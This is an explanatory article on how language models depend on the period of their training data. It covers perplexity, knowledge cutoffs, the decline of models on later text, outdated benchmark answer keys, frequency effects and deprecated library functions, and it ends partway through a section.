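# Language models and the period of their training data: what they carry over and whether they can go beyond it

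## What does it mean for a language model to be overfitted to its training period?

A language model is overfitted to its training period when it does well on text from the years it learned from and worse on later text. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers make one by adjusting a neural network until its predictions fit an enormous collection of text. They then stop adjusting it, and people use it for months or years while the world changes. "Overfitting" also has an older, narrower meaning in statistics, and a model can be badly overfitted to its training period without being overfitted in that sense.

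### From text to finished product

A model predicts tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. A model's vocabulary typically contains 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers. A finite list of whole words could not cover every word, because new ones keep appearing (Barolo's example is COVID-19). With smaller pieces, a model can at least read a word that was not in its training text.

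Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The network takes in the start of a passage and outputs probabilities for the next token. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It does this over trillions of tokens. Nobody enters facts or rules of grammar by hand. The network picks up whatever lowers its prediction error, which depends on what is common and what is rare in the text, known as the training distribution. Much of that text comes from the web. Web pages from the archive Common Crawl make up 85.3% of Dolma, an open collection of three trillion tokens.

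Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train it further on example prompts with good answers (supervised fine-tuning). They also use reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they are rewarded, for example for passing a check. Reinforcement learning can reward an answer that appears in no training text, so post-training is more than imitation of old documents.

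After that the weights usually stay fixed. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Static Models, Dynamic World*, describe models as "trained on static corpora but deployed in a dynamic world". The knowledge cutoff is the date a developer gives for the end of the training data, and a model is already out of date on the day of its release. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with a cutoff of September 2024, a lag of more than ten months. The lag can be shorter, as with Claude Opus 5, whose *System Card* from Anthropic is dated 24 July 2026 and gives May 2026 as the cutoff. But older models also remain available. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists Claude Opus 3, with data up to August 2023, alongside Claude Fable 5, a model from June 2026.

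A chat product's answers depend on the model's weights and on its context, which is all the text the model receives at the time of use. The company begins the context with instructions called the system prompt. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that in the company's own apps this prompt supplies up-to-date information such as the current date. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), in its version of 9 November, has a slot for the date and time and states a reliable cutoff of the end of May 2026. For questions about current officeholders, it instructs the model to give its latest information, warn that this may be out of date and point to web search. If search is on, the results also enter the context. Software developers who use the model through Anthropic's programming interface do not get these prompt updates, so the same weights can give two people different answers to the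 same question on the same day.

Sometimes the prompt has to supply a single fact. The one for Claude 4.6 said that Donald Trump was the current president and was inaugurated on 20 January 2025. According to the software developer and blogger Simon Willison, the model would deny this without that line, because of its cutoff combined with what it had learned about Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. The cutoff alone can't explain the denial, since Anthropic dates the end of Opus 4.6's training data to August 2025, seven months after the inauguration. Plentiful older text can outweigh newer text in the training data, and a model's effective cutoff, the date up to which it knows a subject, is often earlier than the stated one.

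### Perplexity and bits per byte

Researchers can measure how well a model predicts a text by the probability it gives to each token that actually follows. Suppose a model with training data up to May 2026 is given the words "The prime minister of the United Kingdom is". Keir Starmer held the office that May, but Andy Burnham succeeded him on 20 July, according to Xinhua's *Andy Burnham officially becomes British prime minister* (2026), so the correct name depends on when the text was written. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually follows, the surprisal of that token is −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 10 bits for 1/1,024.

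$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{\,\text{average bits per token}} \qquad\quad \text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{total bits}}{\text{bytes of text}}$$

Here is the calculation with invented probabilities, counting each name as one token and each letter or space as one byte, so that both continuations take 13 bytes:

| Continuation | Probabilities of the two tokens | Total surprise | Perplexity | Bits per byte |
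| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keir Starmer | 1/2, then almost 1 | about 1 bit | about 1.4 | about 0.08 |
| Andy Burnham | 1/1,024, then 1/4 | 12 bits | 64 | about 0.92 |

A perplexity of 64 means that the model was as unsure, on average, as if it had to pick among 64 equally likely tokens each time. (The real gap may have been smaller. Labour lost heavily in local elections in May, and calls for Starmer to go were already growing.)

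Perplexity depends on how much text each token covers, so it can differ between models that compress the same text equally well. *Parameter Golf* (2026), which studies a contest in building compact language models, gives figures that illustrate this. The average token covers about 2.4 bytes of text with a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens and about 3.7 bytes with a vocabulary of 8,192. The contest's baseline model used the smaller vocabulary and needed 1.2244 bits per byte, which is about 2.9 bits per token, or a perplexity of about 7.7. A model with the larger vocabulary that compressed the text equally well would need about 4.5 bits per token and have a perplexity of about 23, three times as high.

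Dividing by bytes removes this artefact. *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses the same measure to compare models that cut text up differently, starting from the average loss per token in natural logarithms:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \frac{\text{loss}}{\ln 2}$$

*Parameter Golf* calls bits per byte tokenizer-agnostic, meaning that the score doesn't depend on how text is split into tokens. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) puts that belief first on its list of myths. The tokenizer affects both how many tokens a text takes and how many bits the model spends on each one, and dividing by bytes doesn't cancel either effect. The objection seems right in general, but it matters mainly when two models with different tokenizers have similar scores. Bits per byte is a reasonable measure for testing one model on texts from different years.

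### The strict sense and the loose one

In the strict sense, a model overfits when it does well on its training examples but worse on unseen examples from the same source. It has learned quirks of those particular examples along with the general pattern. Developers check for this by measuring the model's loss on text held out of training.

Language models can overfit in this way when they have too little training text. In an experiment in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), a model made 100 passes over about a fortieth of the text that a standard rule recommends for its size. Its loss on held-out text reached a low of 4.015 on the 16th pass and then rose for the rest of the run, as the model memorized more and generalized less. Training loss does not show this overfitting. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) shows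 that models trained on less unique text, repeated more often, have lower training loss because they overfit.

Overfitting goes away when the training data is repeated only a few times. In *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025), runs that relied mostly on next-token prediction overfitted with 128 repetitions, but with 4 repetitions held-out loss kept falling in every run. A developer with plenty of text can therefore train a large model that shows hardly any strict overfitting.

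A good result on held-out text does not show how well a model will predict text written next year. Developers usually hold text back at random, so the held-out documents come from the same years as the training documents and discuss the same people and events. A model can predict them very well because it has learned its period thoroughly. More text from the same period narrows the gap between training and held-out documents, and could in principle close it, but does not change the gap between that period and a later one.

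Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, measured this second gap directly. They pretrained separate models of 411 million weights on web text from single years and tested each on the other years. Their measure is the excess loss,

$$\Delta L(s,t) = L(s,t) - L(t,t),$$

where L(s,t) is the loss on test text from year t of a model trained on year s. The subtraction matters because some years' text is easier to predict than others'. Web documents grew longer and more compressible over the period, so a raw score could flatter an old model on new text. Both terms are losses on test text, so plain memorization of training examples, which would harm both, is a poor explanation for the difference. The excess loss was smallest for neighbouring years and grew with the distance between them, and it was larger when a model trained on the past faced the future than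 the other way round.

"Distribution shift", a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on, is a more exact term for this problem than "overfitting". A model that captured 2015 perfectly would still do worse on data from 2025, even though nothing was wrong with its fit. People still say "overfitting", I think reasonably, because the practical symptom is the same in both cases, with developers measuring a better score before release than users get.

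### What changes when time passes

Distribution shift covers several different changes, and they cause different mistakes.

The inputs to a model can change while the correct answers stay the same. Thomas and colleagues recall an early handwriting-recognition competition run by NIST, the US standards institute, in which Census workers wrote the training samples and high-school students wrote the official test. Systems with under 1% error on the Census workers' writing did substantially worse on that of the students, who wrote the same characters differently. Web text similarly drifts in topic, grammar and length, although some of the drift comes from how the text is collected. The mix of text changed abruptly in 2017, when Common Crawl widened its coverage.

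The right answer to the same question can also change, as it did in London on 20 July. The model can then fluently give an answer that used to be correct. Such errors can matter more in medicine than when the question is about a politician's name. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a paper on questions about statutes, describes a test of eight models on medical questions where new evidence had overturned earlier conclusions. The models did much worse on questions that needed the current conclusion, and they often gave the outdated one.

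Some questions concern things that did not exist before the model's cutoff. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, suspended access three days later to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. These events came after Opus 5's cutoff, so Anthropic described them in a notice in the system prompt and added that the model knows about them "only from this notice". Without the notice, the model would have no outdated answer to give, and its best reply would be that it doesn't know. Li and colleagues distinguish a further case, in which the answer is not yet settled and a later cutoff would not help.

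### Missing facts and missing ability

Knowing what happened after the training data ended is different from being able to work out something that nobody had written down in that data. The prompt or a web search can supply the name of a new prime minister, but neither will necessarily help with a problem whose solution has not been written down anywhere. Perplexity does not separate the two, because it rises both at an unfamiliar name in a newspaper from after the training period and at a hard step in an argument.

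Claude Opus 5 could solve problems from a contest held after its training cutoff, but it could not report the contest's results unless they were in its context. The 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a proof-writing contest for pre-university students, took place on 15 and 16 July, more than six weeks after the model's May cutoff. Anthropic had the model write four independent solutions to each of the six problems, without search or other tools. A panel of three AI models judged all 24 correct. Human experts then graded one solution per problem, chosen in advance, and gave each full marks, for a total of 42 out of 42. The gold-medal threshold was 29. The US team came second with 207 points, according to the IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026). The model could not have learned this from its training data, nor that Britain changed its prime minister on 20 July.

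New contests make good tests because the organizers vet the problems for originality. *MathArena* (2025) describes a benchmark that uses contests held after a model's release, so their solutions cannot have been in its training data. The olympiad took place after Opus 5's cutoff but eight days before its release, which is slightly weaker protection. In a second test with a similar result, the model scored 90.8% without tools on 49 research-level questions taken from papers of June 2026. In both tests, people had already found the answers, even if the model had never seen them, and olympiad problems are designed to be solved with methods that a well-prepared teenager can learn. Finding an answer that no human has found yet is a harder test of the same ability.

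## How much worse does a model get as the world changes after training?

As the world changes, a language model gets slightly worse at predicting ordinary words and much worse at predicting new names and events. In 2021, researchers at DeepMind tested a model on articles from up to two years after its training text ended. Its perplexity was 6% to 16% higher than that of an otherwise identical model trained on some text from those years. Later researchers have mostly counted right and wrong answers instead. These counts are closer to what users notice but harder to interpret, partly because a model's knowledge rarely stops on the date its developer gives.

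### A stale model against a fresh one

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, trained pairs of models that differed only in the dates of their training text. Each model had 287 million weights, and both models in a pair were trained on the same amount of text. The time-split model's training text ended in September 2017. The control was trained on the most recent text available, including text from 2018 and 2019 but not the test documents. The team tested how well both models predicted the same 24,000 documents, 1,000 from each month of 2018 and 2019. They ran this experiment on two collections of news and one of scientific abstracts.

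| Test text | Perplexity of control | Perplexity of time-split model | Rise | Share of control's training text from 2018–2019 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News, smaller collection | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| News, larger collection | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% | 34.8% |
| Scientific abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% | 14.5% |

The rise is largest where the control had read the most text from the test years, and Lazaridou and colleagues explain the differences between collections the same way. The 16% would have been smaller if the control had read less of that text, so it isn't a general rate at which models get worse with age. A 16% rise in perplexity is also only about 0.2 bits per word.

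The gap widened over the two years in all three collections. The team compared the two models within each month for much the same reason that Thomas and colleagues subtracted a baseline.

The time-split model got worse fastest on proper nouns and numbers, and faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle topics. Its predictions of common nouns got worse more slowly, but there are so many common nouns that they drove the overall trend. The model did badly on political names such as Bolsonaro, Pompeo and Khashoggi. Lazaridou and colleagues also picked out 287 words that were common in the test articles but either absent from the training text or at least five times rarer there. One was "Novichok", the poison used in the 2018 attack on Sergei and Yulia Skripal. The model's perplexity was 110 on the 287 words, compared with 22 overall.

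When one of these words first appeared in an article, perplexity was 695. At its second appearance, perplexity was 76 if the first was still in the model's context and 2,719 if it wasn't. The weights hadn't changed between the two appearances, but the model could copy a word that was still in its context. Web search relies on the same ability when it gives an old model a recent article.

A larger model did not go out of date more slowly. The team trained a time-split model with 448 million weights, 60% more than before. Its perplexity was 5.5% lower, but the gap to the control grew at about the same rate, and by late 2019 the smaller control, trained on more recent text, had the lower perplexity. This test is limited because today's models can be hundreds of times larger, and it can't rule out some benefit from scale, though extra weights can't supply a name that was missing from the training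 text.

How much this matters depends on the task. The team asked models 438 questions about who held which government office in 2019, and accuracy fell substantially as they moved the training cutoff further back. They also gave two models news articles from 2009 and asked about their contents. The model trained on text through 2008 did exactly as well as the one trained on text through 2009, because the answers were in the articles.

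Models seem to get worse on new social media posts at a similar pace. In *TimeLMs*, Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022) trained a model on another 4.2 million tweets every three months and kept each version. They scored the versions on tweets from every quarter of 2020 and 2021, using a variant of perplexity for models that fill in a hidden word from the words on both sides. Scores got almost 10% worse after a year. The version trained on tweets up to March 2020 was 13.7% worse on tweets from the end of 2021 than on tweets from the first quarter of 2020. The pandemic began in that first quarter, so the decline might be smaller in a calmer period.

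### Why knowledge can stop before the stated cutoff

In these experiments the researchers chose the date on which the training text ended. Users of a commercial model have only the stated cutoff to go by, and for some subjects it is years too late. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, found a way to date a model's knowledge of a single source, such as Wikipedia, without access to the training data. A model should be best at predicting the version of a page that it read most often, so they looked for that version:

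1. They took about 5,000 of the most-edited Wikipedia pages and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. They measured the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version.
3. For each month they threw out the highest and lowest 2.5% of the measurements, averaged the rest, and rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1.
4. They took the month with the lowest value as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. The low point is often broad, so it marks a period more than a day.

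They then looked for an explanation in the training data of models whose developers had published it. They searched nearly 4 trillion tokens for copies of the same pages and matched each copy to the month whose version it most resembled.

RedPajama, an open imitation of Meta's LLaMA model, shows the clearest mismatch. Its training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but its perplexity was lowest on page versions from mid-2019. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in that data were versions from before 2023. Most of them came from web crawls. A crawler collects whatever is online at the time, including old copies of Wikipedia pages on other sites, so a crawl from 2023 contains versions going back to 2016.

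Developers try to remove duplicates, but their filters miss many. In one widely used dataset, Cheng and colleagues found two copies of a document that differed only in blank spaces, and other copies that differed only in citation numbers. The developers of one Falcon model left every page on wikipedia.org out of its training data, but the model still best fitted the version of Wikipedia from around January 2020, because the data included copies from other websites.

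The number of copies seems to matter more than the date of the newest one. The developers of the Pile, an older training set, gave extra weight to a Wikipedia copy from March 2020 by including it three times, and models trained on the Pile show a sharp low point in perplexity in exactly that month. Cheng and colleagues compared one of these models, Pythia, with a version trained on the Pile after duplicates were removed. The low point disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier, because removing duplicates had taken out the repeated new copy and left scattered old ones. News articles did not have this problem, since they have no earlier versions that could outnumber them. On New York Times articles, perplexity began to rise in early 2020, just when the tested models' web data ended.

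This method needs the probability that a model gives to each token, which companies often don't release. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, instead asked models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven a week. They tried to include only questions that nobody could have answered reliably before the event, such as the date on which the actor Adan Canto died. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with a reference answer, and a statistical procedure located the dates at which the average score dropped abruptly.

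| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok-4 (xAI) | November 2024 | October or November 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Grok-4 scored about 1.7 out of 2 on events up to late 2024. Its score then dropped, close to the cutoff date xAI gives, although the date in the model's own answer was about a year too early. GPT-OSS-120B's score dropped in September 2023, ten months before OpenAI's date. Its average was only 0.72 before the drop, so the drop probably marks where its knowledge became very thin rather than where its training text ended.

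Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024. At least eleven of the models tested, from nine developers, have a drop dated 19 or 26 February 2023. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4's initial pretraining may have ended in early 2023, with smaller updates afterwards, but nine companies are unlikely to have finished a training stage at the same time. A shared cause is more plausible, perhaps a change in the web data that all the companies use or in the difficulty of the questions.

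Refusals make these dates even less certain. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions about events after its second drop. A model trained to decline such questions may be able to answer more of them than its score indicates.

### Medical guidelines and the supposed pull of the past

Medical guidelines are a good place to look for practical harm because their publishers date every version. *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* compared the COVID-19 guidelines that the Infectious Diseases Society of America issued in August 2021 and June 2023, and turned the differences in treatment advice into 363 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B, whose cutoffs fall after the newer version, scored around 90% or higher. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, which have earlier cutoffs, did significantly worse.

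The researchers credit the fresher training data rather than the size of the models, but their design doesn't separate the two. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 13B are also weaker models in general, and would probably have scored lower even with the same cutoffs as the others. Comparing two models that differ only in the dates of their training data, as in the DeepMind experiment, would settle the question, but outsiders can't train a version of GPT-5 on data from a different period.

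In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test than the COVID-19 study, with 721 questions about changes in medical guidelines whose current versions date from 2008 to 2026. The COVID-19 study found a sudden drop in accuracy, but here accuracy was gradually lower for newer guidelines, with no sharp fall at the cutoff. They suggest this is because other documents have had more time to cite and repeat older guidelines. If they are right, a model's knowledge of medicine is already thin for the last few years before its cutoff.

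Putting the new guideline in the context helps, but models still don't fully apply every change. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the revised text, and the best one fully applied 77.9% of the changes.

In *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested models on questions from a site where people forecast events, sorted by how long before a model's release they had closed. Many models were more accurate on older questions than on those from the last 20 months before release. The researchers call this "nostalgia bias" and suggest that models' understanding of world events remains close to that of 2015.

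The evidence for such a strong claim is weak. Zhu and colleagues treat a model's release date as its training cutoff, although training data usually ends months earlier. Some of the "recent" questions therefore concerned events the model had never read about, which would lower its score on them even if it had no bias. Questions from different years may also differ in difficulty. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, add that the set has few questions from the early years and that its questions are spread unevenly over time.

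Thin coverage of recent years, along with patchy knowledge of which advice belongs to which date, fits both medical studies better than a preference for old facts does. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 15% of the time. When Guan and colleagues asked what an older guideline had recommended, models were only a quarter to a half as accurate as they were on current guidelines. A model that preferred old facts should have done well on those questions.

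### Forecasting after the cutoff

Without search, a model has to forecast the answer to a question about an event after its training cutoff. Dai and colleagues used language models to generate 31,510 questions from daily news between January 2020 and December 2024. A typical one asks whether a committee of the US House of Representatives will vote unanimously for a bill that could ban TikTok. Over the five years, the accuracy of models without search fell by an average of 21.6% on yes-or-no questions and 11.3% on multiple-choice questions. Some drop is inevitable for a model with a cutoff in the middle of that period, because it may have seen the answers to the early questions in training but has to predict the later ones. Dai and colleagues were surprised by how smooth the decline was. Supplying recent news articles could raise accuracy, but the decline persisted.

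Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the questions have serious defects. Even weak classifiers got over 80% of the yes-or-no questions right by using shortcuts. Paleka and colleagues also judge that over 90% of the questions are too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand. One asks whether a body will turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Shortcuts that work equally well every year would raise all the scores, so they don't easily explain a decline, but they do make the scores a poor measure of how well the models forecast.

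Any backtest, meaning a test on past events, can go wrong in similar ways. Suppose that in 2025 a researcher reuses a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth II will live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026. If the model has the test's date, it can deduce that the answer must be no, because a yes could not have been confirmed yet. Paleka and colleagues estimate that the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, can be deduced this way.

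Search makes backtests even harder to trust. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to the years before 2020 and got prominent pages about US politics, though the date had no strong association with US politics until the events of January 2021. Pages also change while their listed dates stay the same. When researchers compare a model with human forecasters, the model may have read the humans' forecasts.

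A stated cutoff can be too early as well as too late. GPT-4o, whose official cutoff was October 2023, answered that it had no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a lucky guess, since newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October. The researchers recommend leaving a margin of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events from after the model's release.

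Live tournaments avoid most of these problems, because nobody knows the answers yet. By late 2026 the best AI systems were close to the best humans. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that, in a tournament run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

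Results are similar on ForecastBench, another ongoing comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. But superforecasters last took part in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment between the two sets. The Institute acknowledges this, and superforecasters who took part stress it in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

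Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters are shown the market's current price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the site did worse than that price, and none reliably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. A system could therefore do respectably on these questions by copying the price. This makes a good score weaker evidence of independent judgement, both for systems and for the superforecasters' median.

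These results are consistent with the decline that Dai and colleagues measured in models without search. The leading system on ForecastBench, from the company Cassi AI, combines the forecasts of several models and looks up recent information, so it can reason from recent evidence even if its weights are months old.

### When the answer key is out of date

Benchmarks also go out of date, which can make an up-to-date model look worse than it is. The answer key for SelfAware, a 2023 set of test questions, gives China as the most populous country. India has since overtaken it, so a model that correctly answers India is marked wrong.

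Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured how common this is. They selected questions whose answers can change over time from five popular benchmarks, and used an automated web search to find the answers as of July 2025. Depending on the benchmark, between 24% and 64% of the answer keys no longer matched. The highest figure is for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions from 2019, and seems doubtful because it would mean that nearly two in three answers had flipped. Human checkers agreed with the search results about 90% of the time, so some of the mismatches are probably search errors.

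Outdated answer keys still affect scores enough to matter. GPT-4o mini was marked wrong for giving the current answer on 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the benchmark. For Llama 2 7B, a weaker model from a year earlier, the figure was 9% to 15%. An outdated key can thus narrow or even reverse a real difference between an older and a newer model. The effect on a benchmark's overall score is smaller, because most of its questions may have answers that don't change.

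Each BoolQ question also comes with a passage for the model to read first, and the passages are as old as the answers. Without the passages, Qwen2.5-7B's answers matched present-day facts 2.7 percentage points more often than they matched the answer key. Adding the passages shifted the model toward answers that were no longer true, and its answers then matched the key 12.2 points more often than they matched present-day facts.

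## Why do older and more common patterns win over newer ones?

Language models repeat older patterns mainly because those patterns are more common in their training text. Pretraining only rewards predicting text well, regardless of a document's age or accuracy. If nine documents in ten give an outdated answer, the best prediction is that the next one will give it too. A date or other text in the context can change the prediction if the training documents connect that text with a different answer. The effect is easiest to study in computer code, because programmers leave old code online for years and library developers publish what changed in each version.

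### Why training reproduces the proportions in the text

The quantity that pretraining reduces is the cross-entropy loss, which is the average surprisal of the text that actually follows. Take a context c, such as a question. Let p(y|c) be the share of training documents in which the answer y follows it, and q(y|c) the probability that the model gives to y. The loss for that context is

$$L(q) = -\sum_y p(y\mid c)\,\log_2 q(y\mid c).$$

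It is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the shares in the data. To see why, subtract the loss of a model that reproduces the shares exactly:

$$L(q) - L(p) = \sum_y p(y\mid c)\,\log_2 \frac{p(y\mid c)}{q(y\mid c)} \;\ge\; 0.$$

The difference can't be negative because ln x is never greater than x − 1 (with x = q/p for each answer). It is zero only when q and p are the same.

Suppose that 1,000 training documents answer a certain question. Of these, 900 give an old answer and 100 give a new one that has since replaced it. Nothing else distinguishes the documents. The average loss then depends on the model's probability for the old answer as follows:

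| Probability of old answer | Average loss |
| --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 3.00 bits |
| 0.50 | 1.00 bit |
| 0.90 | 0.47 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.68 bits |

The loss is lowest at 0.9. A model in the first row would be right nine times out of ten, but its loss is more than six times the minimum, so training would push it towards the wrong answer. Ten copies of the same page also count ten times in the loss, which fits what Cheng and colleagues found with copies of Wikipedia pages.

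Real models don't reach this minimum exactly. A network uses the same weights for many contexts, so what it learns from one question affects its answers to others. Post-training can also move the probabilities away from the proportions in the text, for instance by rewarding the current answer.

### What a date in the question can do

Now suppose that every document opens with its date, and that 20 of those written after the change still repeat the old answer.

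| Date of document | Old answer | New answer | Probability of new answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the change | 880 | 0 | 0 |
| After the change | 20 | 100 | 0.83 |
| All documents | 900 | 100 | 0.10 |

When a question mentions a recent date, only the 120 recent documents count, so it gets the new answer with probability 0.83. The old answer is still nine times as common overall.

Web text is less helpful than this, partly because many pages show no date. If only one document in ten had a date, the proportions among dated documents would be the same, but the network would have only 12 dated recent examples to learn from. Dates can also mislead, since a recent web crawl contains many old copies of pages. If 400 of the old documents were copies that carried a recent date, the probability of the new answer for a recent question would fall to 100/520, or about 0.19.

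If the change happened after the training text ended, no document in that text reports it, and a model with the lowest possible loss would give the new answer a probability of zero for every date in the text. Nothing in the text resembles a question with a later date, so the loss doesn't determine how the model answers one. The model will probably continue the latest pattern it has learned, though it might guess the new answer, especially if people announced the change in advance.

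### Evidence that frequency matters

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) compared how well models answer questions about common and rare facts. For each question, the researchers counted the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer. Models were more accurate when there were more such documents, and the researchers report that the relationship is causal. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the researchers estimated that the models of 2022 would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to answer the rarest questions competitively. Retrieval, which finds documents at the time of use and puts them into the context, made accuracy depend less on the training text.

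Frequency can also affect how well models do on tasks that have a fixed method and one right answer. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested this with shift ciphers, which move every letter a set number of places along the alphabet. The method for undoing a shift is the same whatever its size, but GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, and only 2% with a shift of 2. The three most common shifts on the web are 1, 3 and 13, and 13 is common because internet forums use it to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages for each of these three shifts, and under 3% for each of the other 22.

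GPT-4's accuracy doesn't always follow frequency. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in the web text that the researchers checked, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. The sorting tasks are more convincing evidence. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly in alphabetical order but only 32% in reverse. It scored 82% on sorting numbers in ascending order and 80% in descending order, which are about equally common, so reversing an order is evidently not hard in itself.

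The answer's own probability mattered too. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence from a news site and 13% when it was a jumble of words. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input}) \;\propto\; P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output}).$$

In a cipher, only one output fits the input, so how common each output is as text shouldn't matter. But a network estimates this fit imperfectly, so several outputs remain possible, and the model favours whichever is more common. In one example with a shift of 12, the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but GPT-4 wrote a fluent sentence about not being prepared for the apocalypse.

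Training for reasoning greatly reduced these effects. In a follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested an early version of OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem in a long hidden text before it answers. GPT-4 had formed acronyms correctly 76% of the time from the first letters of words and 3% of the time from the second letters. For o1, the figures were 100% and 99.9%.

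The difference between common and rare tasks reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1 was substantially better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also wrote far more hidden text for the rare acronym task than for the common one, although it was equally accurate on both. These results are from 2024, and current models may well get all of these tasks right. If so, the follow-up suggests that any remaining effect would show up only on harder problems or in the amount of reasoning a model needs.

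For most models, outsiders can only estimate what was common in the training data. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, could measure it directly because the developers of the OLMo models publish their training data. They counted how often the names of 2,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products appeared in 7.4 trillion tokens. Then they repeatedly asked two OLMo models which of two names was more popular, and used the answers to rank the names. The rank correlation with the counts was 0.74 for the model with 7 billion weights and 0.80 for the one with 32 billion, where 1 would mean the same order. The bigger model followed the training data more closely, as one would expect if it comes nearer to the minimum of the loss.

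The high correlations partly reflect the choice of names. The researchers took the 200 most common and the 200 rarest names of each type, and telling famous names from obscure ones is easy. Within each group, the larger model's correlation was only 0.51 for common names and 0.31 for rare ones. Mozafari and colleagues also conclude that the models' judgments follow the training data more closely than they follow real popularity, which they measure by visits to Wikipedia pages. Their correlations don't establish this, because they compare the models' judgments and the Wikipedia visits only with the training data, not with each other.

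### Functions that programmers should no longer use

Programmers usually use functions from libraries, which are collections of ready-made code, and a library's developers often replace one function with another. They usually deprecate the old function first, which means announcing that people should stop using it, and remove it in a later version. In August 2019, the developers of PyTorch, a machine learning library, deprecated torch.gels in favour of torch.lstsq. In June 2021, they deprecated torch.lstsq in favour of torch.linalg.lstsq. Code with any of the three names may still be online and in a model's training data.

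Old code can stay in use for a long time because it often still works. *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries* (He and Xiao, 2026) traced 830 deprecated functions, methods and classes across successive versions of 33 libraries. In 68.6% of cases the old call still ran after the deprecation notice. A programmer who ignores the notice, or a model that tests its own code, may see no error until a later upgrade.

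Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, measured how often models write deprecated functions:

1. They collected 145 pairs of old and new functions from eight popular Python libraries.
2. They searched public code for places where programmers had used one or the other. They found 9,022 pieces of code with an old function and 19,103 with a new one.
3. They cut each piece off just before the line with that function, which gave 28,125 prompts.
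4. They had seven models write the next line and checked whether it used the old function, the new one or neither.

Depending on the model, only 9% to 23% of the lines used either function from the pair, because there are usually many reasonable ways to continue a program. The percentages below are the share of those lines that used the deprecated function.

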